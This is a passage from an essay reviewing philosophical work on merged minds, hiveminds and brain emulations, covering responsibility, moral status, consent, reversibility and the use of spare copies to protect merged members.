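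Lyreskog and colleagues sort the technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how widely information flows.

| Type | How it connects people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | Ordinary messages, as in a group chat | Few new ones |
| UniMind | Direct links between a few brains | The link might create a new joint being |
| NetMind | Software that combines input from many people | Nobody may understand how the group reached its decision |
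| MacroMind | Direct links in all directions among many brains, organised by software | All of the above, and no clear owner for any thought |

The last two types make it hard to hold anyone responsible. A thousand people might each contribute a small part of a decision that none of them could follow and that the software combining their contributions couldn't explain. If two people merge, do something harmful and then disconnect, the mind that did it no longer exists.

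Lyreskog and colleagues suggest using reversibility as the test. If nobody can separate the members again, we have to treat the whole as one individual. If someone can, we may hold each member responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen. Members wouldn't be responsible if they couldn't have foreseen what the merged mind would do, or that they would become part of it. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it could leave an injured person without compensation, so whoever operates the link should probably have to insure it.

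### Whose interests count

On the usual view, a group matters only because of what it does for individuals. List gives a reason for this view that applies whatever species the members belong to. An entity can matter for its own sake only if it is conscious or could become so, meaning that there is, or could be, something it is like to be that entity. List believes that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information very tightly, with fast feedback throughout, as a mammal's cortex does. People in a company exchange very little information by comparison, so the company isn't conscious, however well it reasons.

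This is a claim about how brains happen to work, based on a theory of consciousness that other scientists dispute. If it is right, ten emulations with millions of connections between them might be a single conscious being that mattered morally for its own sake, while ten that only sent one another messages would be like a company, where only the members matter in that way. The safeguards would then have to protect the merged being too, even against former members who wanted to separate. List doesn't discuss mergers, and regards a conscious company as science fiction.

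List's premise also leaves an emulation's own status unclear. He doubts that conventional computers integrate information in the right way, but thinks machines built more like brains might. So, depending on its hardware, an emulation might talk and vote exactly as a person would without having any interests to protect.

Schwitzgebel calls the resulting choice the full rights dilemma. We may enslave and kill huge numbers of persons if we deny these beings rights, but we may sacrifice people for nothing if we grant rights to what turn out to be empty machines. Schwitzgebel considers a compromise in which a being with a 15 per cent chance of being a person gets 15 per cent of a vote, but finds it unsatisfactory because it would make real persons second-class citizens. Copying makes the compromise worse, because a thousand copies of such a being would still have 150 votes between them. Schwitzgebel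 would prefer that nobody create beings whose status is in doubt, but expects that people would value the technology too much to hold back.

### The defence of hiveminds

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* questions whether individuals should matter most. In the broad sense, a hivemind is any group whose members together form a further agent of some moral importance, so many people already belong to one. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, can't be recovered from it, and have no separate moral value. Danaher and Petersen see these as ends of a scale, and they give four reasons for defending the narrow kind as one desirable future among others.

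- Intimacy: people want to overcome the barriers between them, and merging would remove those barriers.
- Achievement: large problems already need many minds, and closer union would solve more of them.
- Impartiality: people who no longer saw themselves as separate would have no reason to put themselves first.
- Meaning: many people find meaning in belonging to something larger, and a merged mind might outlive any individual.

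The argument from achievement is the strongest, though it supports closer cooperation more than it supports dissolving anyone. The argument from impartiality is weaker. A merged mind would have no favourites among its former members, because they would no longer exist, but it could treat outsiders as selfishly as any person does. Lyreskog and colleagues also doubt that merging would make anyone more impartial. The hope of a longer life depends on the member surviving the merger, because a member who no longer exists doesn't live longer when the merged mind does.

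One of the three objections Danaher and Petersen answer is that people can't give up their individuality. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that whatever shares a single body has to agree on a single plan of action, which makes each human being the basic kind of agent. Danaher and Petersen reply that this is true only with present technology, as Korsgaard accepts, and that some people already have little sense of a lasting self.

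Another objection is that regimes which put the collective first have killed millions. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were pursuing other goals, such as equality or national glory, and forced people to take part. They also suggest that past attempts may have failed because the technology for real unity didn't exist. This suggestion is not very reassuring, because a regime that could remove people's sense of being separate would meet less resistance and might do more harm.

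The remaining objection is that nobody can validly consent to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that slavery is terrible because slaves keep their sense of self but lose their freedom. They argue that members who keep enough individuality in a hivemind should be free to withdraw, and that joining one that dissolves the self is more like choosing euthanasia than slavery. They advise trying moderate forms of hivemind before doing anything irreversible.

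This reply covers people who stay separate and people who vanish, but not the cases in between, which may be the worst. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one mind could dominate a merger and leave the other "locked out", still present but unable to speak or act. That person would be in much the same position as the slave, and outsiders might not know.

### Consent, separation and spare copies

Zohny and Savulescu also list the loss of identity and of mental privacy among the possible harms. A sudden merger might destroy a person's identity by breaking the links between their earlier and later memories, intentions and character, which would be a kind of death, while a slow one might preserve those links. They think medical ethics can handle most cases by asking about each patient's interests, as long as those interests can still be identified. For example, they see no reason why anyone should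 have to go on sharing experiences if one partner wants to leave a merger and the other doesn't.

At a minimum, members should not be merged without their consent. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone to merge would be murder. But consent has two weaknesses. First, a person may be unable to judge a choice that will change their values, because they would judge it by values they are about to lose. Second, competition may leave them little choice. Sotala and Valpola suggest that if one emulated worker was 0.1% better than the next and would accept unlimited copying, every employer in a trade might choose that worker. If merging gave a similar advantage, emulations that refused might not earn enough to keep running. Sotala and Valpola therefore raise the possibility of restricting mergers to protect people who don't want one.

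Someone could set conditions in advance, for instance that the link must end if it changes their core values. To show the difficulty, Zohny and Savulescu describe a patient who agrees to brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, provided it preserves her personality. The tremors improve, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up new interests. Doctors offer an adjustment that could restore her old personality, and she refuses because she likes the new one. A merged mind might likewise not want to obey the instructions of the people who formed it.

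A stronger condition would set a date on which the link switched off, even if the merged mind objected, so that each person could decide alone whether to resume. This requires separation to be possible, and Sotala and Valpola say nobody knows whether there is a stage after which separating would cause serious damage. It also raises a moral problem, because if the merged mind has become a new person, switching off the link may end that person's life. Both problems should be smaller after a day than after ten years, which favours short trials with long gaps between them. A slow merger may preserve identity better, but it makes the point of no return harder to see.

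Sotala and Valpola suggest that an emulation who wants their identity to survive could stay out of the merger and send a copy instead. This protects the original but does little for the copy, which has the same fear of losing itself and may refuse to go. It doesn't protect privacy either, because the copy takes all the original's secrets into the merger, including those that friends shared in confidence.

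A spare copy could still act on behalf of the copy that merged. To do so, it would have to be running on a computer that the group didn't control, and have the right to inspect the merged mind and ask a court to separate it. It would also have to act fairly soon, because after several years apart it would know less about what the merged copy would have wanted.
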